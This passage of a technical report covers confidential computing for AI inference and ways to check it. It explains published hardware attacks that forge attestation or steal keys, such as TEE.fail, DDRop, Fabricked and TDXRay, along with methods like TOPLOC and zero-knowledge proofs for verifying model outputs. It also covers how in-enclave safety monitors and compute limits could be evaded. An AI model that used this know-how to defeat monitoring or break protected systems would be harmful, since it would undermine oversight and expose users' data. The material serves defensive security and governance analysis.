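NVIDIA also expects to replace the bounce buffer. With a compatible processor, a Blackwell GPU could access the virtual machine's private memory directly while hardware encrypts the connection. This would save copying, but the virtual machine would have to trust the GPU with that access.

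### Which clouds, chips and models support it

Customers can already rent protected virtual machines from the largest cloud providers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists offerings from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. AWS's Nitro Enclaves rely on its own Nitro System, so customers have to trust AWS for both the cloud and the protection. Tencent also rents out protected virtual machines, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026).

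Support on accelerators is less uniform. NVIDIA offers it on the Hopper and Blackwell products described above. Gloria Z notes that Google and Apple mention protected GPUs and TPUs in their designs for private AI services, but this is weaker evidence of support than a TPU that any customer can rent and attest. The public evidence for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, is weaker still. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the H100 as their example of an accelerator with built-in protection and don't mention Trainium.

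A provider can attach an unprotected accelerator to a protected virtual machine, but the data then travels to it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight".

Open-weight models are the easiest to run in trusted execution environments (TEEs), because customers can load them without anyone's permission. Some providers load the model for the customer, and Phala advertises this service for a DeepSeek model. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI features for their own users, and Tinfoil sells access to models in TEEs.

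Closed frontier models are harder to get with this protection because customers can't load the weights themselves, so the developer has to offer a protected service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain how to build such a service but don't announce one for Claude. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an AI agent in an AWS enclave and checks its attestation. If the agent sends its prompts to Claude's ordinary API, Anthropic still receives them. A cloud company's support for protected virtual machines also isn't evidence that the closed models it sells run inside them.

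The provider may be able to read prompts even when a model runs in a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish systems that protect the model's weights from systems that protect the customer's data. In the first kind, the provider may still decrypt prompts at its gateway. Customers should therefore ask where prompts are decrypted, because "runs in a TEE" could describe either kind.

### What the provider can no longer see

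Preventing a provider from reading prompts stops it from misusing them, but also from noticing that a customer is using the model to write malware or plan fraud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that a TEE disables debugging tools, traces and counters, which makes it "impossible to monitor or alter execution" from outside.

If an attacker exploits a bug in the serving software and takes control of it inside the TEE, the hardware also hides the attacker's activity from the provider, as thoroughly as it hides the contract. Investigators with access to the hypervisor, which Mandiant had in the VMware intrusions, would find only encrypted memory and whatever records the protected software had sent out.

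The provider can still measure network traffic, power use and response times, and it knows which account is paying. A server that suddenly sends out far more data than its answers require is worth investigating. But the provider could rarely use these signs to tell whether someone is prompting the model to commit fraud or for a legitimate purpose, such as writing a novel.

Strict protection also makes ordinary faults harder to diagnose. Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's engineers when they investigated the bugs of 2025, even though they could read some conversations. With strict protection, they could have read only conversations that users chose to share.

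How much this matters depends on who controls the software inside. A customer who rents a protected virtual machine can install its own security tools there and loses only the provider's help. A customer of a managed service can't, so there may be no monitoring unless the provider built it into the service beforehand.

### Monitoring inside the protected area

Pattern Labs and Anthropic focus on preventing leaks. They recommend reproducible builds from source code that every party can audit, and logging each time the key service decrypts the weights. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping that service offline until someone needs it.

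A log of key use could reveal a thief who tries to decrypt the weights on another machine. It would not reveal abuse of the model, because a server may decrypt the weights once at start-up and then process millions of prompts. It also would not reveal an intruder who takes over a server that has already decrypted the weights. The log's usefulness also depends on who runs the key service. If the cloud company runs it, an intruder with the right administrator account could change the access rules, and the customer might never see the record.

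An analysis by Gloria Z goes further, proposing that the measured software inside the TEE pass every prompt through a safety classifier. She wrote it for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. Flagged material would go to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do. The software would also check whether a user may access the model and add a summary of its activity to a transparency log. Attestation would show that the monitoring software had loaded, without anyone reading ordinary conversations.

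This has one advantage over monitoring on an ordinary service, which is that users could find out in advance what the provider looks for. But it conflicts with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's rule that the protected program should use prompts only to answer them. Every classifier and log adds code that handles private text and could leak it.

Publishing the classifier would also help abusers, who could run it on their own computers and reword a request until it passed. If the provider published only a hash, users couldn't tell whether the classifier flagged fraud or political opinions.

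The gaps in start-up measurements also affect monitoring. Gloria Z warns that unmeasured settings or attacks after start-up could leave the classifier present but switched off. Performance counters might help detect unusual workloads, but researchers have used them to extract secrets from protected virtual machines.

Another weakness is that attestation covers one virtual machine, not the whole data centre, so the operator can start a second virtual machine without monitoring. This matters to a regulator looking for forbidden training, but not to a customer who has checked the machine handling its requests. In Gloria Z's example, an operator with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days. Gloria Z suggests comparing declared work with power use and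 network traffic, but considers the problem unsolved.

To detect intrusions, the protected software could watch for unexpected programs or connections and send alerts out of the TEE. An attacker who controls the software could send prompts out by the same route. Limiting alerts to a few fixed codes would reduce that risk but give investigators little information.

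## Attacks that defeat hardware protection

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated the memory protection in Intel's and AMD's server processors. Some attacks require brief physical access to the server. Others require only control of the host's software. In the least intrusive attacks, the attacker only observes how a protected virtual machine uses hardware it shares with the host.

An attack can break secrecy by exposing a prompt, break integrity by letting the attacker change the virtual machine's data, or falsify the attestation report. False reports are the worst for detection because customers rely on them to confirm that their data is protected.

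### Equal data, equal ciphertext

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt each block of a virtual machine's memory roughly as

C = Encrypt(K, a, P),

where K is the key, a is the block's physical address and P is the data. Nothing in this formula changes with time, whereas the encryption between processor and GPU includes a number that changes with every message. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext C appears twice.

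Suppose a program that screens loan applications keeps writing "approve" or "reject" to the same memory address. Someone recording the ciphertext sees two patterns, one for each decision. Once they learn one applicant's result, they can read all the others without the key.

*TEE Anchor* identifies this repetition as a major cause of two physical attacks disclosed in 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In both, the attacker inserts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

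Battering RAM and another attack from that year, WireTap, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Both broke Intel's SGX, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. WireTap matched recorded ciphertext against a dictionary of known values, using equipment that cost about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. Battering RAM cost under $50. It made two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker could read and change SGX data and falsify reports from SEV-SNP virtual machines.

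### How TEE.fail recovered a signing key

Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to record. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that hobbyists could still record it for under $1,000, using second-hand laboratory equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The cheaper equipment could observe only one of the server's memory channels, but an attacker who controls the host can choose which data goes through that channel.

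The researchers targeted the key that certifies a server's attestation keys. An Intel-signed program on each server signs with this key. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, it splits k into w-bit chunks and looks up each chunk in a table of 2ʷ precomputed results.

Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the entries in this table. They then watched which entries the program used, and each one revealed a chunk of k. With four-bit chunks, for example, 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit number.

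Knowing k is enough to calculate the private key d. In this kind of signature, the two published numbers r and s satisfy

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n,

where h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. Rearranging gives

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n.

The researchers needed to observe only one signing operation. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a customer checking it would have found no missing security fixes.

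With the stolen key, an attacker could produce a validly signed report describing any software, on a computer with no TEE. A customer who followed the attestation procedure perfectly would then send a prompt to a machine whose operator could read it.

Protecting Intel's signing program better would not be enough, because other secrets also pass through memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from an SGX program in Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to get the master key that protected the whole network's data. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine. That server had AMD's ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop a device attached to the memory.

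### A GPU report from another computer

The GPU's report is separate from the processor's quote, so the customer relies on the measured software in the virtual machine to request the report from the attached GPU. An attacker who can forge the quote can run different software, get a report from a protected GPU in another computer, and present that report to the customer with the forged quote.

Chuang and colleagues used a GPU report from another computer to get two applications through NVIDIA's attestation while they ran without any TEE protection. Both applications were built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers under TDX, and one was a front end for a language model. The researchers didn't have to break the GPU's encryption or firewall, because the work didn't have to run on the GPU that produced the report.

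### Making memory writes disappear

WireTap and TEE.fail record the data passing between the processor and memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that interferes with that data. It blocks selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the old encrypted data stays in place and the processor later reads it as if it were current. The encryption does not detect this because old data still decrypts correctly. It lacks what security engineers call freshness, a guarantee that the processor reads the most recently written data.

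On TDX, dropping certain memory writes let an attacker's virtual machine reach any physical address. The researchers used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor request the contents of its memory. They could then restore the original settings, and the victim would keep running with its attestation status unchanged. They also replaced the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one, so a backdoored system would pass attestation.

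TDX's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, blocks the attack on the victim's settings but doesn't stop an attacker from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. The effects on SEV-SNP were more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory, which might have attracted attention. DDRop runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes. After that one visit, the attacker can do everything else remotely.

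### Fabricked and AMD's memory table

The attack in *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) requires control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware, but no physical access. AMD's security model treats both as untrusted, and cloud companies often design their own motherboards.

An AMD server processor consists of several chips joined by an internal network. The start-up firmware sets some of this network's routing rules and is supposed to have them locked before the operating system takes over. AMD's security processor failed to check that this had happened, which made the following attack possible:

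1. Malicious firmware skips the lock.
2. The security processor starts to fill in the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory.
3. The hypervisor changes the routing so that these writes never reach the table.
4. Start-up finishes without an error, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there.

The hypervisor can then give itself permission to change protected records. One of these records contains an encrypted bit that determines whether debugging is allowed. The attacker can't choose what the bit will decrypt to, but can keep overwriting the ciphertext until debugging works. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the expected number of attempts is two. Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 attempts in 1,006 trials, and the average attack took 1.59 milliseconds. Once debugging is on, the host can read and change all the virtual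 machine's memory.

The attacker does this after the customer has checked the machine, and the virtual machine can't detect the failed attempts. In a second attack, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into the record of a malicious one. Every time, the security processor then signed a report containing the false measurement.

In Fabricked, genuine AMD hardware signs the false attestation report, but the measurement in it belongs to software other than what is running. The attacker doesn't steal a signing key, as in TEE.fail, so replacing the key would not help, but a firmware update can.

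AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the updates for this flaw, CVE-2025-54510. The last column gives the minimum firmware value that a customer should accept in an attestation report.

| Processors | Update released | Minimum value |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, with an additional mitigation bit |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| EPYC 9005 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

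The CVE description lists only "some Zen 5-based products", although AMD also issued updates for the older processors. Schlüter and colleagues tested only one model, the Zen 5-based EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable motherboard for older processors. They didn't try the attack on a commercial cloud, where providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have disabled the machine.

### More attacks through the host

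The fix for Fabricked doesn't protect the table from Mior, a separate flaw. *Mior* (2026) describes another way to stop the security processor from filling in the table, by diverting the processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The researchers used a graphics card, which could return the values the processor expected if it checked its work, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They enabled debugging in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on.

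AMD's firmware fix for Mior is dated 12 August 2026. The attack became public in November, but AMD planned to give server makers the platform update only in December.

Other researchers have attacked the same table or the processor around it. *RMPocalypse* (2025) affected all three generations of AMD processors that support SEV-SNP. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor write values chosen by the attacker. *Staleus* (2026) makes the security processor and the main processor read different contents from the same memory, which lets a hypervisor read and change a fully attested virtual machine.

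Skyfall, made public alongside Mior, compromises only the secrecy of data. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's saved data remains in the processor's cache, where the hypervisor can read it. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but they first changed the test machine's operating system to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique for running the virtual machine one step at a time.

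A stolen root secret can be harder to fix than any of these flaws. AMD ties its attestation keys to firmware versions so that a processor with old firmware can't sign a report as if it had the latest fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret seed behind these keys from EPYC Milan processors, the 7003 series. Someone with the seed could calculate the key for a newer firmware version. Customers could then no longer use the minimum value in AMD's table to check whether that processor has the fixes.

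Most of these software attacks target AMD, but that doesn't show Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both, but dropped Intel because its checks on the internal network are proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published enough source code for outsiders to find the mistake. In a review of TDX 1.5, Google notes that earlier assessments had found several vulnerabilities in Intel's technology too.

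### Prompts revealed by memory access

A host can learn about a prompt without decrypting memory or changing anything in the virtual machine. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines what Intel's TDX still reveals to the hypervisor.

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer converts the text to numbers by looking up words or word fragments in a table in memory, so the locations it reads depend on the text. Encryption hides the contents of those locations, but the host manages the virtual machine's memory and shares processor caches with it, so the host can find out roughly which locations the tokenizer reads and in what order. If the tokenizer is public, as it is for open-weight models, an attacker can work out where each word is stored and reconstruct the prompt.

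The sequence of memory locations could reveal the parties' names and the price in a contract. The host sees blocks of memory, not individual words, so some locations may match several words, but the attacker can often tell from context which one is right. The researchers reconstructed prompts this way in tests with two open models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

The virtual machine keeps running the right software with the right weights, so its attestation report is accurate. A customer would receive normal answers.

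The host can observe a virtual machine more closely by interrupting it after every instruction. Intel added a defence against this in version 1.5.06 of its TDX module. *TDXploit* reports that attackers could predict how the defence behaves and then step through the virtual machine one instruction at a time with over 99.99% accuracy, higher than without the defence. AMD describes another attack, PowerHooK, which extracts parts of encryption keys from the processor's own power readings.

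Hornetz and colleagues point out that most deployments exclude such leaks from their threat model and leave application developers to deal with them. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP, and its *SNPeek* bulletin advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data. An ordinary tokenizer works by making such accesses. A provider could rewrite it to read its whole lookup table for every word, but this would be slower. If the service accepts token numbers, the customer could run the tokenizer on its own computer, which would prevent this leak but perhaps not others later in the process.

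### Could the customer have noticed?

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What fails | Could the customer have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access and control of the host | Secrecy and reports | No; forged reports look genuine |
| Battering RAM | Physical access and control of the host | Secrecy, integrity and reports | No; the fault begins after the start-up checks |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the host | Secrecy and reports | No, unless the customer accepts only processors it knows to be in safe places |
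| DDRop on TDX | Brief physical access and control of the host | Secrecy, integrity and reports | No; the victim's attestation status stays the same |
| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | Secrecy, integrity and reports | Not the attack, but the report can show that the fix is missing |
| Mior | The same, and a plug-in device | Secrecy, integrity and reports | Not from the measurement, which the attacker can forge |
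| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy | Probably not |
| Theft of the Milan seed | Control of the host | Reports | No; a report could falsely claim the latest firmware |
| TDXRay | Control of the hypervisor, used only to observe | Secrecy | Probably not; frequent interruptions might slow the service |

### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the physical attacks work. Intel states in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

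This position makes sense if the customer fears an intruder on the provider's network. The intruder may control the hypervisor, but the provider's guards and locked racks keep them away from the memory slots. For that customer, Fabricked is much more worrying than TEE.fail.

Excluding physical attacks makes less sense if the customer fears the provider, because the provider owns the building and employs the people who replace memory modules. De Meulemeester and colleagues list other ways to get physical access, including a rogue contractor, tampering while a server is in transit, and a government order. A promise to protect data from the operator is much weaker if it excludes everything the operator can do by opening the server. Chuang and colleagues advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", but many users hoped to avoid relying on that trust.

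TEEs still make abuse harder, because an administrator who could once copy a prompt by typing commands now needs equipment, skill and physical access to the right server. That should deter casual snooping and make secret access to thousands of servers expensive. But a stolen attestation key reduces this advantage, since an attacker can open one server and use its key to sign attestation reports for many others. If the attacker can divert the customer's connection, the opened server doesn't have to belong to the customer's provider.

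### What the defences can fix

Physical security is the most direct defence. A provider can seal its servers, record who opens them, and require two people to be present. These measures work against a single dishonest technician, but a customer who distrusts the provider itself also needs an independent inspector to check the servers and seals.

Proof of location is aimed at attackers who run a server at home. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes assuring customers that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services started adopting such checks after TEE.fail. A stricter version accepts only listed processors known to be in secure places, so a key stolen from any other processor is useless. *TEE Anchor*'s proof of ownership has a similar purpose. In each case, somebody has to vouch for the location, and the provider's technicians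 can still reach the servers.

Revocation means refusing to trust a key or firmware version after discovering that it is unsafe. It works reasonably well for Fabricked, because customers can reject reports with values below AMD's minimum. But the first update came out 115 days after the researchers told AMD about the flaw on 3 August 2025, and customers had no public list of minimum values until AMD published its bulletin 139 days later, on 14 April 2026.

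Schlüter and colleagues observe that cloud providers have to know about a flaw in confidential computing before their customers, so that they can patch it, but the providers may be the attackers. The usual advance notice to providers can therefore alert an attacker before the customers at risk.

A stolen key is harder to revoke because Intel first has to know which one was stolen. TEE.fail extracted a key from a fully updated server, and if a thief uses such a key without being noticed, Intel has no reason to put it on a revocation list. Keys that expire quickly would limit the damage only if the attacker couldn't extract the next one.

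The lasting remedy for physical attacks is memory encryption whose output changes with every write and which detects old data. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had both protections for up to 512 megabytes of memory, but Intel dropped them when it extended SGX to as much as a terabyte on servers. In a simplified design with an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, protecting a terabyte of data would take another 125 gigabytes for counters, which the processor would also have to protect from tampering.

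*TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for such hardware as of 2026. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so providers would have to replace the processors in their servers.

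## Checking inference by recomputation or cryptographic proof

A customer who doesn't trust the provider's hardware can ask for evidence about the computation itself. The provider commits to what it computed, usually by handing over hashes, and a verifier then checks some or all of it. The verifier can run the same model on the same input and compare the results, or check a cryptographic proof from the provider without running the model.

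The provider has to commit before it knows which parts the verifier will check. Otherwise it could do those parts honestly and cheat on the rest.

### How many steps to check

Suppose 1% of the steps a provider has committed to are false, and a verifier checks 300 of them at random. The chance that all 300 are honest is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier catches at least one false step with a probability of about 95%. The formula for planted secrets applies here too, and gives the chance of catching the provider as

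1 − (1 − fd)ᵐ,

where f is the share of false steps, d is the chance that a check recognises a false step, and m is the number of checks. If checks never miss a false step, about 3/f of them give a 95% chance.

A check that always recognises a false answer needs far fewer answers than the statistical tests described earlier. In the earlier example, an auditor needed nearly 20,000 answers for an 80% chance of catching a provider that substituted 5% of them. With this check, 59 answers give a 95% chance of catching the same provider, because the verifier judges each answer separately instead of looking for a small shift in an average.

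Spot checks work best against a provider that cheats to save money, since it has to cheat often to save much. Like random test prompts, they are unlikely to catch an intruder who alters only a few answers.

The random choice also has to come from outside the provider. Some protocols calculate it from the provider's own commitment, which saves a round of messages. But a dishonest provider can then keep changing its commitment slightly until the choice misses the false step. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) tried this attack on the small model GPT-2, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They recommend that the provider register a single commitment for each request before anyone reveals the random number.

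### Why two honest runs can differ

Recomputation is complicated because the same model doesn't always give exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1,001.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers can slightly change the result, and that order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is processing. *Hawkeye* (2026) also attributes differences to rounding rules that chip documentation leaves unspecified. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token depends on it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000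 runs, even though it always chose the most likely token.

One solution is to remove the variation between runs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that controls its hardware and software tightly enough for two runs to match bit for bit, so a verifier only has to check whether the outputs are equal. This is harder for a provider that uses several kinds of GPU or changes its software often. Most of the methods below therefore accept small differences and try to distinguish them from cheating.

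### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer, to check inference. The method uses only the large activations because they change little when the order of additions changes.

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, with their positions.
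2. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial. The resulting fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the activations from those tokens in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
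4. The verifier compares its activations with the fingerprint. It accepts the answer if no more than 38 of the 128 values differ in scale and the remaining digits are close enough.

Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in scale on at most 28 values. At least 67 values differed when the provider secretly added an instruction to always praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when it used another model. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these experiments, which included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and they expect slight retraining to be much harder to detect.

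A fingerprint also doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheap model, run it through the promised model, and send the correct fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes most of the incentive to cheat, because the provider still has to run the promised model. But they note that processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so a provider could still save money. A provider that wants to manipulate an answer could also produce a correct fingerprint for any text it chose.

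### Sharing the random numbers

Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, checks how the provider chose each token. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. Common serving software adds to each score a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they get the same gᵢ and should nearly always pick the same token.

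When the provider picks token t and the verifier picks token v, the difference is

δ = (ℓᵥ + Tgᵥ) − (ℓₜ + Tgₜ).

If they pick the same token, δ is zero. Rounding can reverse a near tie, which gives a small δ. A different model produces larger δ values more often. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched.

This score, averaged over 300 tokens, separated 4-bit copies from the original model almost perfectly. Detecting when only the key-value cache had been compressed to eight bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model running on a mixture of GPUs, the standard score did not reliably detect when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0, but a version that gave more weight to rare, large differences did.

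The second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses activations into a short fingerprint by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. It detected 4-bit copies from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints. It doesn't require a shared seed, but like TOPLOC it can't show how the provider chose the tokens.

Customers can already use Token-DiFR on open models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling. A dishonest provider could pass this check by using the promised model only for those requests. Customers can check ordinary requests only if the provider lets them set the seed and discloses its sampling method. The verifier also has to see the prompt and the answer, so a customer who hires an outside verifier shares its text with another company.

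### Checking models with secret weights

TOPLOC and both DiFR methods require the verifier to have the weights, so outsiders cannot use them to check closed models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, in which the provider recomputes parts of the work inside a TEE. The customer chooses which parts but never receives the weights.

AFTUNE divides fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The provider stores the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. After training, the customer picks some blocks, and the TEE recomputes them from the stored values. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the provider can't change a value between blocks without causing a mismatch. The checks start from the customer's data and a hash of the base model, so they, like attestation,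 can't reveal a backdoor already in that model.

This record-keeping slowed fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 11% to 28% and took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. The same approach slowed inference by 7% to 15%, and checking part of an answer took 18 to 27 seconds.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on which blocks the customer checks as well as how many. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of blocks gives an 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the provider poisoned 10% of the training examples, checking a random 20% of blocks would catch it only 36% of the time. Checking 10% of the blocks that receive the training data would raise that to 98%.

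Attackers can also hide changes within the tolerance for rounding. With a common 16-bit number format, an attacker could change an answer by adjusting activations by less than the normal rounding error. This is difficult to do while a customer is waiting for an answer, because calculating the adjustment takes time, but Jin and colleagues still recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check answers.

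*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by keeping fewer records. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model and commits to the scores behind each token choice. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic, reveals its identity after receiving the answers, and demands proof of how far the scores were from the full-precision model's.

A single audit often misses 8-bit compression. Guo and colleagues detected it in 1.3% to 10.3% of requests, depending on the model and the questions, compared with at least 42% when they substituted a smaller model. With f = 0.1 and d = 0.01 in the formula above, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection, assuming that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't recognise the auditor. The record-keeping slowed the service by 1% or less, but each audit took 400 to 900 times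 as long as the original answer.

The paper presents IMMACULATE as needing no trusted hardware, but its prototype runs the audits in an Intel TDX enclave, so the experiments don't measure the overhead of a purely cryptographic version. AFTUNE also uses Intel's TEEs. Someone who can break these TEEs, as in the attacks described earlier, could falsify the results of either method.

### Bills for hidden tokens

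Comparing answers can't reveal whether a provider has inflated the bill for hidden reasoning tokens, but an IMMACULATE audit checks whether the token count agrees with the choices the provider committed to. Guo and colleagues prove that false tokens are a special case of model substitution, but didn't test this experimentally.

They also cite *CoIn* (2025), by Sun, Wang and colleagues, which specifically addresses these bills. The provider makes a fingerprint of each hidden token and combines the fingerprints in a tree of hashes. The top hash commits the provider to all of them, and an auditor can check selected branches without reading the full reasoning. Since a provider could fill the tree with meaningless text, *CoIn* also tests whether the hidden tokens are relevant to the answer. Neither method can detect whether a provider has raised the bill by making the real model reason for longer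 than necessary.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a hosted model with a published commitment c, a prompt x and an answer y, the statement is:

the provider knows weights w that match c, and running the model with w on x gives y.

It may seem impossible to check this without the weights or a full recomputation. But checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. To check a claim that Y = WX, a verifier can pick a random row of numbers r and compare

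rY with (rW)X.

If Y is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, and calculating them takes far less work than multiplying W by X. For this simple check, the verifier needs W. In a cryptographic proof, the provider instead supplies the few values the verifier needs and evidence that they match the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof also masks those values with random numbers, so the verifier learns nothing about the weights from them.

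Generating the proof is the slow part. zkLLM, a 2024 system, proved one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model in under 15 minutes. Karvonen and colleagues give the time as 803 seconds, plus 986 seconds to commit to the model. At 803 seconds each, separate proofs for every token of a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. That is probably an overestimate, because one pass can cover many tokens. When Lim and Yong doubled the text from eight tokens to 16 on a much smaller model, the proof took only 4% longer.

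Lim and Yong scaled cryptographic proof to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters by proving only part of the computation. They divided the model into 163 chunks, committed to the values passed between them, and proved five. Two of these connect the computation to the prompt and the answer, and the other three were chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes, and checking it took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. Running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires took 97.4% of the total time, which implies more than half a day for a text of at most eight tokens.

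This small sample gives little assurance about one answer. If a single chunk outside the two fixed ones is false, an audit has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of checking it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. The system also lacks the random masking, so it is not zero-knowledge and its proofs may leak information about the weights.

Converting a model to whole numbers can also change its answers. An early conversion of a model with 1.1 billion parameters produced nonsense. After Lim and Yong corrected the conversion, the converted model and the original had the same most likely next token about 85% of the time. A valid proof therefore shows what the converted model would answer, which may differ from the answer of the model on an ordinary GPU service.

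### Tracing an output to the code that produced it

Start-up measurements can miss later intrusions. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EVOLVE, a system that monitors a model while it runs inside a protected virtual machine.

Before deployment, the provider rebuilds its program so that a small monitor checks nearly every memory write and every jump whose target is chosen at run time. If code belonging to a model other than the one the customer requested tries to change the answer, the monitor marks the run as invalid. The hardware then signs a report covering the input, the output and this mark. This could reveal an intruder who secretly sends a request to a smaller model within the same virtual machine.

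With monitoring, requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. These classifiers are far simpler than language models, so the slowdown for a large chatbot is unknown. EVOLVE also relies on Intel's hardware being secure and does not address physical attacks.

### What each method can reveal

| Method | What the provider must do | Who needs the weights | Cost | Largest model tested | What it can reveal |
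|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Record fingerprints | Verifier | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one pass by the verifier | 70 billion parameters | A different model, prompt or number format |
| Token-DiFR | Share the seed and sampling method | Verifier | One pass by the verifier | 30 billion | Compression, altered tokens and sampling bugs |
| AFTUNE | Store and hash intermediate values, and run a TEE | Provider | Fine-tuning 11–28% slower and answers 7–15% slower on the largest model | 14 billion | Skipped training, poisoned data and altered weights |
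| IMMACULATE | Commit to token scores and answer audits | Provider | Service up to 1% slower; audits take 400–900 times as long as answers | 70 billion | Frequent substitution or compression, and in theory false token counts |
| zkLLM | Prove the whole computation | Provider | 803 seconds per pass | 13 billion | Any departure from the committed model |
| Lim and Yong's sampled proofs | Prove selected chunks | Provider | 21 minutes per proof, after more than half a day running the model | 70 billion | False results in the chunks checked |
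| EVOLVE | Rebuild its software and run it in a TEE | Provider | 1.07–2.13 times the normal running time | Small classifiers | Interference with an answer inside the virtual machine |

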